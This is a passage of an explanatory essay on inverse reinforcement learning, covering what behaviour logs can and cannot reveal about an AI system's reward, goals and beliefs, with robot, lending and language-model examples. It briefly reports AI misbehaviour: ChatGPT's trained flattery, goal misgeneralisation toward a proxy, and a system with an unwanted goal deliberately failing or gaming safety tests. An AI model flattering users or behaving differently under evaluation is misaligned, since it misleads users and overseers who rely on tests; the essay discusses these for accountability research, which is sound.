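Here *λ* measures how random the agent's choices are, *T* gives the chances of moving between states, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this happens because behaviour depends only on the differences between the actions available in a state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the proof to continuous states and actions, where rewards for events that never happen are also undetermined.

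If *v* is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is *λ* times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This reward fits the record perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates what the agent does. The parents would learn only that the robot goes round playgrounds because it gets points for doing so.

### What different kinds of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain uncertain about a reward function if an analyst had unlimited data of various kinds.

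| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes |
| Recorded trajectories of such an agent | The same, plus all rewards in places the agent cannot reach |
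| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of the same kind | Also the scale, and sometimes more |

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. When an agent compares two stretches of behaviour, it errs more often the closer the two are in value, so its error rate shows how far apart they are, while error-free comparisons show only which is better. But comparisons reveal the reward of whoever makes them, so they would help the parents only if the robot itself could rank whole trips.

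How a reward divides among outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose a child steps in front of the robot on one crossing in ten. The robot might lose 2 points on every crossing. It might lose 20 points when a child steps out and nothing otherwise. Or it might lose 3 points on a clear crossing and gain 7 when a child steps out. In each case the robot loses an average of 2 points per crossing, so all three robots would leave the same log.

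Suppose that in the school holidays a child steps out on half of all crossings, and that the robot knows this. The robot that dislikes every crossing still loses an average of 2 points per crossing, but the one that dislikes meeting children now loses 10. The robot that likes meeting them now gains an average of 2 points, and would cross even if going round were a minute quicker. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards may depend on outcomes, the inferred reward for an action can take any value once the chances of its outcomes have changed. The term-time log therefore cannot guarantee anything about the robot's behaviour in the holidays.

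### Features that always occur together

An analyst can rule out exotic rewards by allowing only a few sensible features, but the features may themselves be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that every playground in the robot's district has a raised kerb round it. Let *p* be the penalty for a playground and *k* the penalty for a kerb, both in minutes. Every crossing in the log involves one of each, so the two recorded trips show only that

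1 ≤ *p* + *k* ≤ 4

The record fits a reward function that penalises only playgrounds (*p* = 2, *k* = 0), one that penalises only kerbs (*p* = 0, *k* = 2), and one that favours playgrounds but penalises kerbs (*p* = −3, *k* = 5). A million more trips in the same district would determine *p* + *k* but not the two values separately. Bayesian methods cannot help here, because when two reward functions give the record the same probability, their relative odds stay as the prior set them.

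If the analyst never thought of kerbs, the program would attribute the whole penalty to playgrounds, and the fit would be just as good. The same problem arises with a bank's lending algorithm if nearly all applicants from one district also have short credit histories.

The robot's behaviour at a playground without a kerb can show which explanation is right. If crossing the playground would save 1 minute, the robot goes round when *p* = 2 and *k* = 0, but crosses when *p* = 0 and *k* = 2. If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, we need to observe several such trips. At *β* = 1, it goes round with probability 0.73 if it avoids playgrounds and 0.27 if it avoids only kerbs, so each detour multiplies the odds that it avoids playgrounds by about 2.7. Five detours in a row multiply those odds by nearly 150.

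Even then, nobody has shown that the robot avoids children. It may be avoiding the soft surface under the swings. To test that, someone would have to send it past the same playground when it was empty, or past a group of children on an ordinary pavement.

### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh turned this kind of test into a general method. They call ambiguities such as the zero reward and the choice of units "representational", and accept that no experiment will remove them. They call others "experimental", which an investigator may be able to eliminate by choosing the agent's environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*, passing through a square *y* when that makes the route no longer. The agent may want only *x*, or it may also want *y* a little. Moving the walls shows that it does want *y*, and that it will go there instead of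 to *x* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* at least 11.

In the ideal case, the experimenter can set the probabilities of moving between states freely. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each round of choices eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst. For every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment tests many states at once, so about 21 experiments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to a precision of 0.01.

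No regulator can rearrange a city like that, but Amin and Singh also tried a more modest version, in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the estimated value of at least one square was wrong by more than 5 points, even for the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings. The researchers then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward functions as they could. They proved that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

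Cao and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices are noisy in a known way, observing it pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, usually identifies that reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

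The second environment need not come from an experiment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one agent would be enough if its surroundings change and it adapts to them. The parents might therefore learn something from the robot's logs from before and after a road closure that they could not learn from either log alone. Rawat and Rust report a proof that enough variety between environments can guarantee good predictions in a new one even if the reward is not fully identified. All these results assume that the reward stays the same, so a software update in the week of the road closure would spoil the comparison.

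Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value the agent used. A regulator could reasonably ask the operator for that value.

### When the system's beliefs are unknown too

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the robot's beliefs about the world. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that without this knowledge, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two lead to the same actions. But an experimenter who knows the goal can learn about the beliefs. For example, if an AI system's goal is to cure patients, the experimenter can vary how common each form of a disease is and note when the system switches treatments. The switching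 point reveals how effective the system believes each treatment is. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to whole causal models, but it requires an agent that performs well under a great many interventions.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much an observer can conclude without such a programme of tests. They suppose that the agent acts on a world model, a set of equations giving the effects of each decision. One of the variables is a score *Y* between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the decision with the highest expected score according to its model. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the scores, but not the equations. To relate these observations to the model, they assume grounding, which means that the agent is right about what each decision leads to in the environment where the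 observer has watched it.

The environment then changes so that some factor *Z* always has the value *z*. The agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision without knowing which of the world models that fit the record the agent is using. It is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their first theorem gives an exact test. In the simplest case, where *Y* is either 0 or 1 and the agent knows nothing else about the individual case, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* in favour of decision *d* if

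P(*z*, *Y* = 1 under *d*) − P(*z*, *Y* = 1 under *d*\*) − (1 − P(*z* under *d*\*)) > 0

The first two terms are the shares of cases in which *Z* already had the value *z* and the decision succeeded. The bracket is the share in which *Z* had another value, so nobody saw what would have happened at *z*. The test assumes the worst about these unseen cases, that *d* would have failed and *d*\* would have succeeded in all of them. If *d* is still ahead, a grounded agent will not choose *d*\*.

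Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Poor | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Poor | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Good | Well | Well |
| 5 | Poor | Ill | Ill |

Doctors now consider using the system for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Among the recorded patients, 40% had good blood pressure and did well on B, 20% had good blood pressure and did well on A, and 60% had poor blood pressure. The test for ruling out A gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the test for ruling out B gives 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. Neither result is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The advantage the system assigns to B could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

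Bellot and colleagues support this with two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. Under one, once everybody has good blood pressure, B cures 80% of patients and A cures 20%. Under the other, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. The system has seen too few patients with good blood pressure for its past choices to rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of the recorded patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the test would have ruled out A.

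The bounds loosen as the assumptions weaken. If the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities), the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors count as healthy, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the system's notion relates to the doctors', both bounds fall to −1 and the record is no help. Observing the system in several environments can tighten the bounds.

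Most investigations start from that worst case. IRL methods assume the beliefs to infer the goal, while Bellot and colleagues assume the goal to narrow down what the beliefs could be. An investigator who knows neither needs other evidence about one of them, such as the map stored in the robot's memory.

A forum may also want to know whether the system was treating people fairly according to its own model. Bellot and colleagues define this by how the expected score would change, in that model, if the same person had belonged to another group. They prove that the record of behaviour is compatible with a range of changes that is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. If a lending system's average score for applicants from one district is 0.7, the change could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. No record of behaviour can therefore show that the decisions were unfair, or even roughly fair,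 according to the system's model, though a forum can still measure unequal refusal rates.

They say the same about harm in their introduction, but their theorems show that an observer can calculate limits on the harm a system expects to cause. By their definition, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better on the alternative. In the medical example, 40% of patients recover on A and 40% stay ill on B. Nobody receives both treatments, so these could be the same people or entirely different ones. The share that the system expects to harm by choosing B is therefore between 0 and 40%. An observer can also calculate limits on the system's estimate of direct discrimination, meaning the effect of group membership with everything else held fixed.

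### What a forum may conclude

Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application at hand. People trying to hold an AI system's makers and operators to account can therefore adopt the rule of making a claim about the system's goal only if it is true under every reward function that fits the record.

The two trips show that *p* + *k* is at most 4, so under present conditions the robot would cross a kerbed playground to save 5 minutes. This is true whether its reward function penalises playgrounds, penalises kerbs or even rewards crossing playgrounds, and rescaling or shaping that function makes no difference. An expert should state that the finding assumes the robot is rewarded for saving time and always takes its best route. The parents can put the finding to the operator and demand a justification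 without knowing why the robot ever goes round.

The record does not show whether the robot cares about children, so the operator cannot establish that it does by pointing out that it went round on the second trip. The claim could be true if *p* = 2 and *k* = 0, but it is false if *p* = 0 and *k* = 2, and both pairs of values fit the record equally well.

Once the robot can make mistakes, no reward is strictly impossible, so the rule has to cover the rewards that together have most of the posterior probability, say 95%, which makes the rule harder to satisfy. With *β* = 1 and the three candidate penalties considered earlier, a combined penalty of 5 minutes still has a probability of 0.23 after two trips, and a robot with that penalty would be as likely to go round as to cross. The claim about saving 5 minutes therefore fails after two trips. It passes if the robot makes each choice five times,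 because a penalty of 2 minutes then has a probability of about 0.98.

Under this rule, a forum can still dismiss a reward function as implausible, such as one that rewards a robot for being near playgrounds and penalises it for being near kerbs. But it should do so openly, as an assumption that either side can dispute with evidence such as design documents. A reward function that only penalises being near kerbs is plausible, because kerbs can damage wheels. An operator that wants credit for the robot's caution around children can test it at a playground without a kerb, and is much better placed to do so than the parents.

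## Whether the system has a goal, and how rationally it pursues it

Parents and an operator who argue over whether the delivery robot avoids playgrounds or kerbs both assume, perhaps without noticing, that the robot is trying to avoid something and that it is fairly good at achieving its goals. An inferred reward function describes what a system was working towards only if both assumptions are true, and no one can confirm either from a log of journeys.

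### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

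Two robots with opposite reward functions can leave identical logs. The first loses 1 point a minute and 2 points a crossing, and its planner always chooses the highest-scoring route. The second gains 1 point a minute and 2 points a crossing, and its planner always chooses the lowest-scoring route. When crossing saves 4 minutes, the second robot would lose 4 points and gain 2 by crossing, a net loss of 2, so it crosses. When crossing saves 1 minute, it would lose 1 point and gain 2, a net gain of 1, so it goes round. The first robot makes the same choices because its scores are the same with the signs reversed.

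Testing a robot in a playground without a kerb could show whether it was avoiding kerbs, but no new environment can distinguish these two robots, because they would behave alike everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. Without some assumption about the planner, the record of behaviour therefore does not rule out any goal.

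For many purposes this doesn't matter. Parents who ask whether the robot will cross to save 5 minutes get the same answer for both robots. But if an engineer found and corrected a reversed sign in the second robot's planner, the robot would begin to seek out playgrounds and long journeys, and nobody could have predicted this from its log.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple explanations hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite, although most people would dismiss the second robot as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that response by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both parts adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

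The shortest explanations are useless. One combines a planner that always produces the observed policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Programs for these are barely longer than a program for the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running an explanation's planner on its reward function yields the policy.

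Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account of a human being would be longer, since it would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is a single character. Preferring simpler programs still fails if simplicity is measured by running time as well as length.

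The conjecture is less convincing for a delivery robot than for a person. Software that minimises a weighted sum of minutes and crossings is short, and may well be the shortest way to produce the robot's policy. The sensible explanation would then be roughly as simple as the useless ones, rather than more complex, but simplicity alone still could not single it out.

### Evidence from outside the record

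Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about goals or rationality that nobody can derive from observation. People constantly judge each other's aims and lapses and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The assumption that the delivery robot is trying to save time is a normative assumption.

Investigators can also examine an AI system in ways that they cannot examine a person. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Her call fits both goals, although they are opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, an investigator could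 read the code to see whether it calls when the cards make a win likely or when Bob's behaviour makes a loss likely.

This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. That may be true of a conventional route planner, but a neural network consists of a great many unnamed numbers, and someone has to work out what they represent.

Training records also help, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well. A system that reliably sought low scores would be unlikely to emerge from training unless two errors happened to cancel out. This makes the worst-route robot improbable, but it does not show what a trained system does pursue, as OpenAI discovered with ChatGPT's flattery.

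An investigator with a working copy of the robot can also give it ten times as long to compute each route. Detours that disappear were probably mistakes, and those that remain probably reflect its reward function. This test still assumes that more computing time brings a system closer to its goal, which is easy to defend for route-finding software. Merely repeating the same trip a thousand times is less useful, because it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

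### Which mistakes about rationality do harm

No analyst will describe a planner perfectly, so it matters which errors would change the conclusions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, given unlimited data, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality can get the coefficient *β* wrong and still rank every possible policy correctly, because the mistake only rescales the rewards. If the robot has *β* = 1 and loses 1 point per minute and 2 per crossing, an analyst who assumes *β* = 2 will infer penalties half as large, but will still find that a crossing is as bad as 2 minutes.

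However, the analyst has to let the value of a minute vary. If the analyst fixes it at 1 point, the robot's choices imply a crossing penalty of 3 on the 4-minute trip and 1.5 on the 1-minute trip, and no single penalty fits both.

A wrong value of *β* is the only error about rationality that always preserves the full ranking of policies. If the analyst needs only to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann assumption works for any agent that, in every state, chooses its best action more often than any other. The analyst could therefore use it for a robot that occasionally takes random wrong turns, but not for one that usually takes the same wrong turn.

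An error in the discount factor, which sets how much less the agent values later rewards, can be far more damaging. Suppose the robot can drive straight to a customer or stop at a depot on the way. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the robot's is 0.98. The analyst could take any reward function that fits the log, add 990 points for driving to the depot and subtract 1,000 for driving on from there. At 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 when the robot sets out, so the two changes cancel and the altered function fits the log just as well. At 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, so the altered function would make the depot 10 points more attractive to the real robot than the original would. Scaling up both changes would widen this gap without limit.

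Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give nearly correct results, contrary to a tentative assumption in the earlier analysis. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A tiny error in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of moving between states, can produce a distance of 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions.

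These are worst cases, and they depend on reward functions with large amounts that cancel out. Limiting the reward to a few features, such as minutes and crossings, may exclude these cases, provided the true reward has that form. A cautious analyst could also repeat the inference with several discount factors and report only the findings that hold for all of them.

### Systems that are still learning

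Some systems change while the analyst is watching. A lending model might adjust its decisions as borrowers repay or default, and a new robot might try several routes before settling on one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from such behaviour.

The first assumption is only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify a good action almost as well as the learner can, by copying its latest choice, but cannot learn how the other actions compare. A robot that always takes the same route may have a reward of 1 for that route and 0 for the rest, or the same reward for all of them. It has no regret in either case, so any estimate of its rewards will be badly wrong in at least one case, however long the log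 is.

The observer can do better if the learner's estimates converge on the true values and its choices are Boltzmann-rational. The observer then counts how often the learner has taken each action and infers rewards from the logarithms of those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, and the average error falls towards zero as the record grows if the learner improves at a reasonable rate. The observer must know *β*, and the learner must have tried every action. The limit is loose when the learner takes some actions rarely.

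Once a robot has settled on a single route, an analyst can infer that it prefers that route, but not how many extra minutes it would accept to avoid a playground. An analyst with a short log could also misread the robot's early trips. If it crossed playgrounds in its first week only to find out how long the crossings took, the analyst could wrongly conclude that it places no weight on avoiding children.

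### Four things an inferred reward might be

Suppose an analyst has dealt with all these problems and reports that the robot treats a crossing as equivalent to 2 minutes of travel. People could still interpret that figure as the reward used in training, the designers' intention, a goal represented inside the robot, or a compact summary of what the robot did.

These differ in cases of goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal during training and keeps pursuing it when the two diverge. For example, the robot's designers might want it to keep away from children. They train it with a penalty of 2 points for crossing a playground, in a district where every playground has a kerb. Kerbs are easy to detect, so the robot learns to avoid those. The operator then moves it to a district without kerbs, where it drives across playgrounds whenever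 doing so saves time.

| Reading of the inferred reward | What is true of this robot | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Penalty for playgrounds | Training code and records |
| Designers' intention | Keep away from children | Design documents and testimony |
| Goal represented inside the system | Avoid kerbs | Tests that read and alter its internal states |
| Summary of behaviour | In the first district, any playground and kerb penalties that add up to 2 | Correct predictions of trips not used for fitting |

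A report based on the first district that gave "2 points for each playground" would match the training reward and summarise the behaviour correctly, but it would be wrong about what the robot had learned and would not mention children. IRL directly supports using the number only as a summary of behaviour. Using it as evidence of the training reward, the designers' intention or an internal goal requires the other kinds of evidence in the table.

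*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in a real language model. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its wasted moves, 75% were towards the key.

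Arghal and colleagues wanted the model to reach the goal square. A reward function fitted to its moves would probably also include a small bonus for keys. They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, but their experiment does not show whether any training reward favoured keys. They also did not look for a key-seeking goal inside the model.

### Useful prediction or internal cause

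Some philosophers would say that a system has a goal if attributing one to it summarises its behaviour well, and that nothing more is required. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* illustrates Daniel Dennett's view with a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens in a bear's head. On Dennett's account, that usefulness justifies attributing the belief, and the same is true of goals.

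The opposing view is that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The example of the kerb-avoiding robot seems to support this view, since "it avoids playgrounds" predicted every trip in the first district even though it was false. But a follower of Dennett can answer that this description failed in the second district, where "it avoids kerbs" would have succeeded. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, suggest that true goals may be distinguished from spurious ones in this way, because a true goal continues to predict behaviour when conditions change.

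The reply works as long as someone can observe the system in the conditions that matter. But Arghal and colleagues mention that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves that goal. Its behaviour under test would then be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to examine the system's internal workings.

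MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it chooses at random:

MEG = max over *β* of E[Σ (log *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

Here *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) is the probability that an agent with that goal and coefficient *β* would choose *d* in state *s*, *n* is the number of options, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Using the best value of *β* allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

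MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also predicts 80%, and the average log probability of its choices is −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, but so does one that always goes away from it, because the measure allows *β* to be negative. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish between a goal and its opposite, though they note that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

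For the delivery robot, any penalty between 1 and 4 minutes predicts both recorded choices perfectly, so the score is again the maximum, 2 × 0.69 = 1.39. But a robot that tossed a coin at each playground would make the same two choices one time in four, so a maximum score on two trips is weak evidence that the robot has any goal. MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a small simulated world. When they enlarged the target area, an optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well.

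The score also depends on what the goal may refer to. If a reward function can refer directly to the system's own actions, any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They would rather measure it towards effects in the world, which requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment.

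A low score can also reflect lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests whether models use the abilities they have when a task requires several at once. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those models are now old, but the finding matters for IRL because an analyst who assumes that a model always does its best may mistake a lack of effort for a preference for the poorer result.

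Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the grid from its internal activations. The probe identified roughly three in four squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate picture of the grid. An analyst who saw only the moves might have inferred a weaker desire to reach the goal.

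Overall, however, fewer moves were optimal on the reconstructed map (about 83%) than on the real grid (87%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because the model represents positions only vaguely. The reconstructed maps did better once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

More importantly, altering the activations that the probes had read, one layer at a time, did not change the model's moves. The researchers could change its moves only by altering every layer at once, at other points in the text, and they regard the causal link as an open question. On this evidence, an expert witness could say that the model behaved as if it wanted to reach the goal square and was also drawn to keys, but not that the map the probe found guided its moves.

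## Turning an inferred reward into an explanation people can check

A court can understand an expert witness who says that a language model seemed drawn to keys. Many IRL methods produce results that are much harder to put into words. Adversarial IRL, for instance, stores the reward in a neural network, which returns a score for any situation but no reason for the score. If an analyst gave the parents such a network to explain the delivery robot, they could use it to score many street corners and still understand the network no better than the robot's own software.

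### Looking for patterns in a network's scores

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to describe a deep reinforcement learning model from its outputs. They trained an "expert" model to summarise news articles, rewarding it for a high ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. They then used adversarial IRL to train a discriminator and a novice model that imitates the expert. They used the discriminator to score every word in the expert's summaries and looked for patterns in the scores.

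Possessive wh-pronouns (in practice, the word "whose") had the highest average score, followed by possessive pronouns such as "its". Normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated, was 0.42 between a word's score and its frequency, 0.24 between score and length, and 0.20 between score and part of speech. The researchers concluded that the model prefers pronouns to nouns and that a word's length influences it more than its part of speech does.

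These statements are easy to follow, but none of them mentions overlap with a human summary, which we know the expert's training rewarded. Mutual information has no sign, so we cannot tell from the figure of 0.24 whether the model favours long or short words. The novice, which learned only from the discriminator's scores, reached 14.21 on one version of ROUGE, compared with the expert's 42.80. Xie and colleagues regard this gap as normal for IRL, and adversarial training is notoriously difficult. But a forum should hesitate to accept an explanation drawn from scores that could not be used to train another model to write like the expert.

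### Named features and decision trees

An analyst can avoid the problem by allowing only a weighted sum of named features. "Lose 1 point a minute and 2 points a crossing" is then the robot's entire inferred reward, and a parent can work out by hand what it implies for any route. But a weighted sum cannot express a condition. If the robot avoids playgrounds only when children are on them, separate weights for playgrounds and children will not capture this, because the weight for children would apply equally on an ordinary pavement.

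A decision tree can express an inferred reward as a series of questions. The first might be whether the robot is on a playground. If it is, the next might be whether a child is within ten metres. The robot would lose 20 points if so and 1 point if not. An analyst who has a reward network can record its scores for many situations and fit a tree to them. To build the tree, a program tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates high scores from low ones, and repeats this within each branch.

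In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) mention both this approach and learning the reward as a tree from the start, and warn that readable forms can perform worse. A tree that imitates a network can also be wrong, either because it copies the network inaccurately or because the network itself describes the system inaccurately. Xie and colleagues did not use a tree for text because trees become hard to read as the number of features grows.

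### Rewards written as programs

A computer program can express more than a weighted sum, and a programmer can still read it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write reward functions in Python and improved them by a process modelled on evolution:

1. The language model sees some of the expert's trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions. Each should give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to those of an agent acting at random.
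2. The system calculates each function's fitness, *f*(*r*) = E[log *D*(*s*)] over the expert's states + E[log(1 − *D*(*s*))] over the others. Here *D* is the discriminator from adversarial IRL, with the written function *r* in place of a network.
3. It picks functions at random, favouring the fitter ones, and shows the language model their code along with states they misjudged. The language model rewrites the code, the fittest versions survive, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations.
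4. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples. An agent that scores well without behaving like the expert has found a flaw in the reward.

The researchers tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", and on MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies. The table compares agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's reward, or with an older adversarial method, using success rate for BabyAI and total reward for MuJoCo.

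| Task | True reward | GRACE | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI: open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| BabyAI: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| MuJoCo: four-legged "ant" | 6,239 | 5,707 | 4,308 |
| MuJoCo: humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,512 |

On BabyAI, GRACE needed only 8 expert trajectories per task, compared with the 2,000 given to the adversarial method. On all 20 levels, its reward functions scored every expert state in the test data above every negative one. But perfect accuracy did not guarantee the right reward. On the level with the matching door, which the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen it before, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward.

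Sapora and colleagues also report that, on a task about opening two doors in order, the search often produced a reward that ignored the order. The search treated only the last state of a successful run as a positive example, and that state may not show which door was opened first. On a task about sorting balls into rooms, the search sometimes produced a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A reader who knows the task can find such an omission in the code, and the researchers note that adding a suitable negative example easily corrects it.

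They also inferred rewards from recordings of people using the Clock app on Android phones, and used those rewards to train agents on three clock tasks in the simulator AndroidWorld. The reward functions again separated the positive and negative examples perfectly. This is weak evidence, because the negative recordings came from other apps, and a function that only detected the Clock app would have rejected most of them.

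The published reward code for setting a timer is more informative than the accuracy score. It gives 0.2 points for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the first digits correctly, and 100 for the exact time. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even if the timer has not started. If the instruction contains no number, the code defaults to one minute. A user whose timer never ran could point to the relevant line and ask the company to justify it.

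However, people can understand reward code only if they know what its variables mean. The function for a simulated one-legged hopper gives a bonus when "feature 0" is negative and another when "feature 5" is positive, because those features usually have those signs in the expert's states. Nobody could tell from this whether the function rewards speed or balance. Sapora and colleagues deliberately withheld any description of the environment to keep the comparison fair, but a real investigator could supply the names. Images are harder because a short program cannot easily recognise a cat, so the researchers suggest letting the code call separate image-recognition models.

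### Why this and not that

People who question a decision usually have an alternative in mind. The parents want to know why the robot crossed the playground instead of going round it. If the inferred reward's features are named, an analyst can answer by scoring both routes. Suppose crossing the playground takes 10 minutes and going round it takes 14. Both routes also cross one main road, for which the inferred reward includes a penalty of 3 points.

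| Feature | Across the playground | Round it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes (−1 each) | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| Playground crossings (−2 each) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Main roads (−3 each) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | −15 | −17 | +2 |

The robot crossed because this saved 4 minutes and it treats a crossing as no worse than 2 minutes of travel. The explanation leaves out main roads because they affect both routes equally. The table also shows that the robot would have gone round if crossing had saved less than 2 minutes. Parents who think 2 minutes is far too low can now challenge that specific figure.

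The total is more reliable than the separate rows. If playgrounds always appear with kerbs in the record, the analyst should combine them in one row, "playground with kerb", because the record can't show the effect of playgrounds alone.

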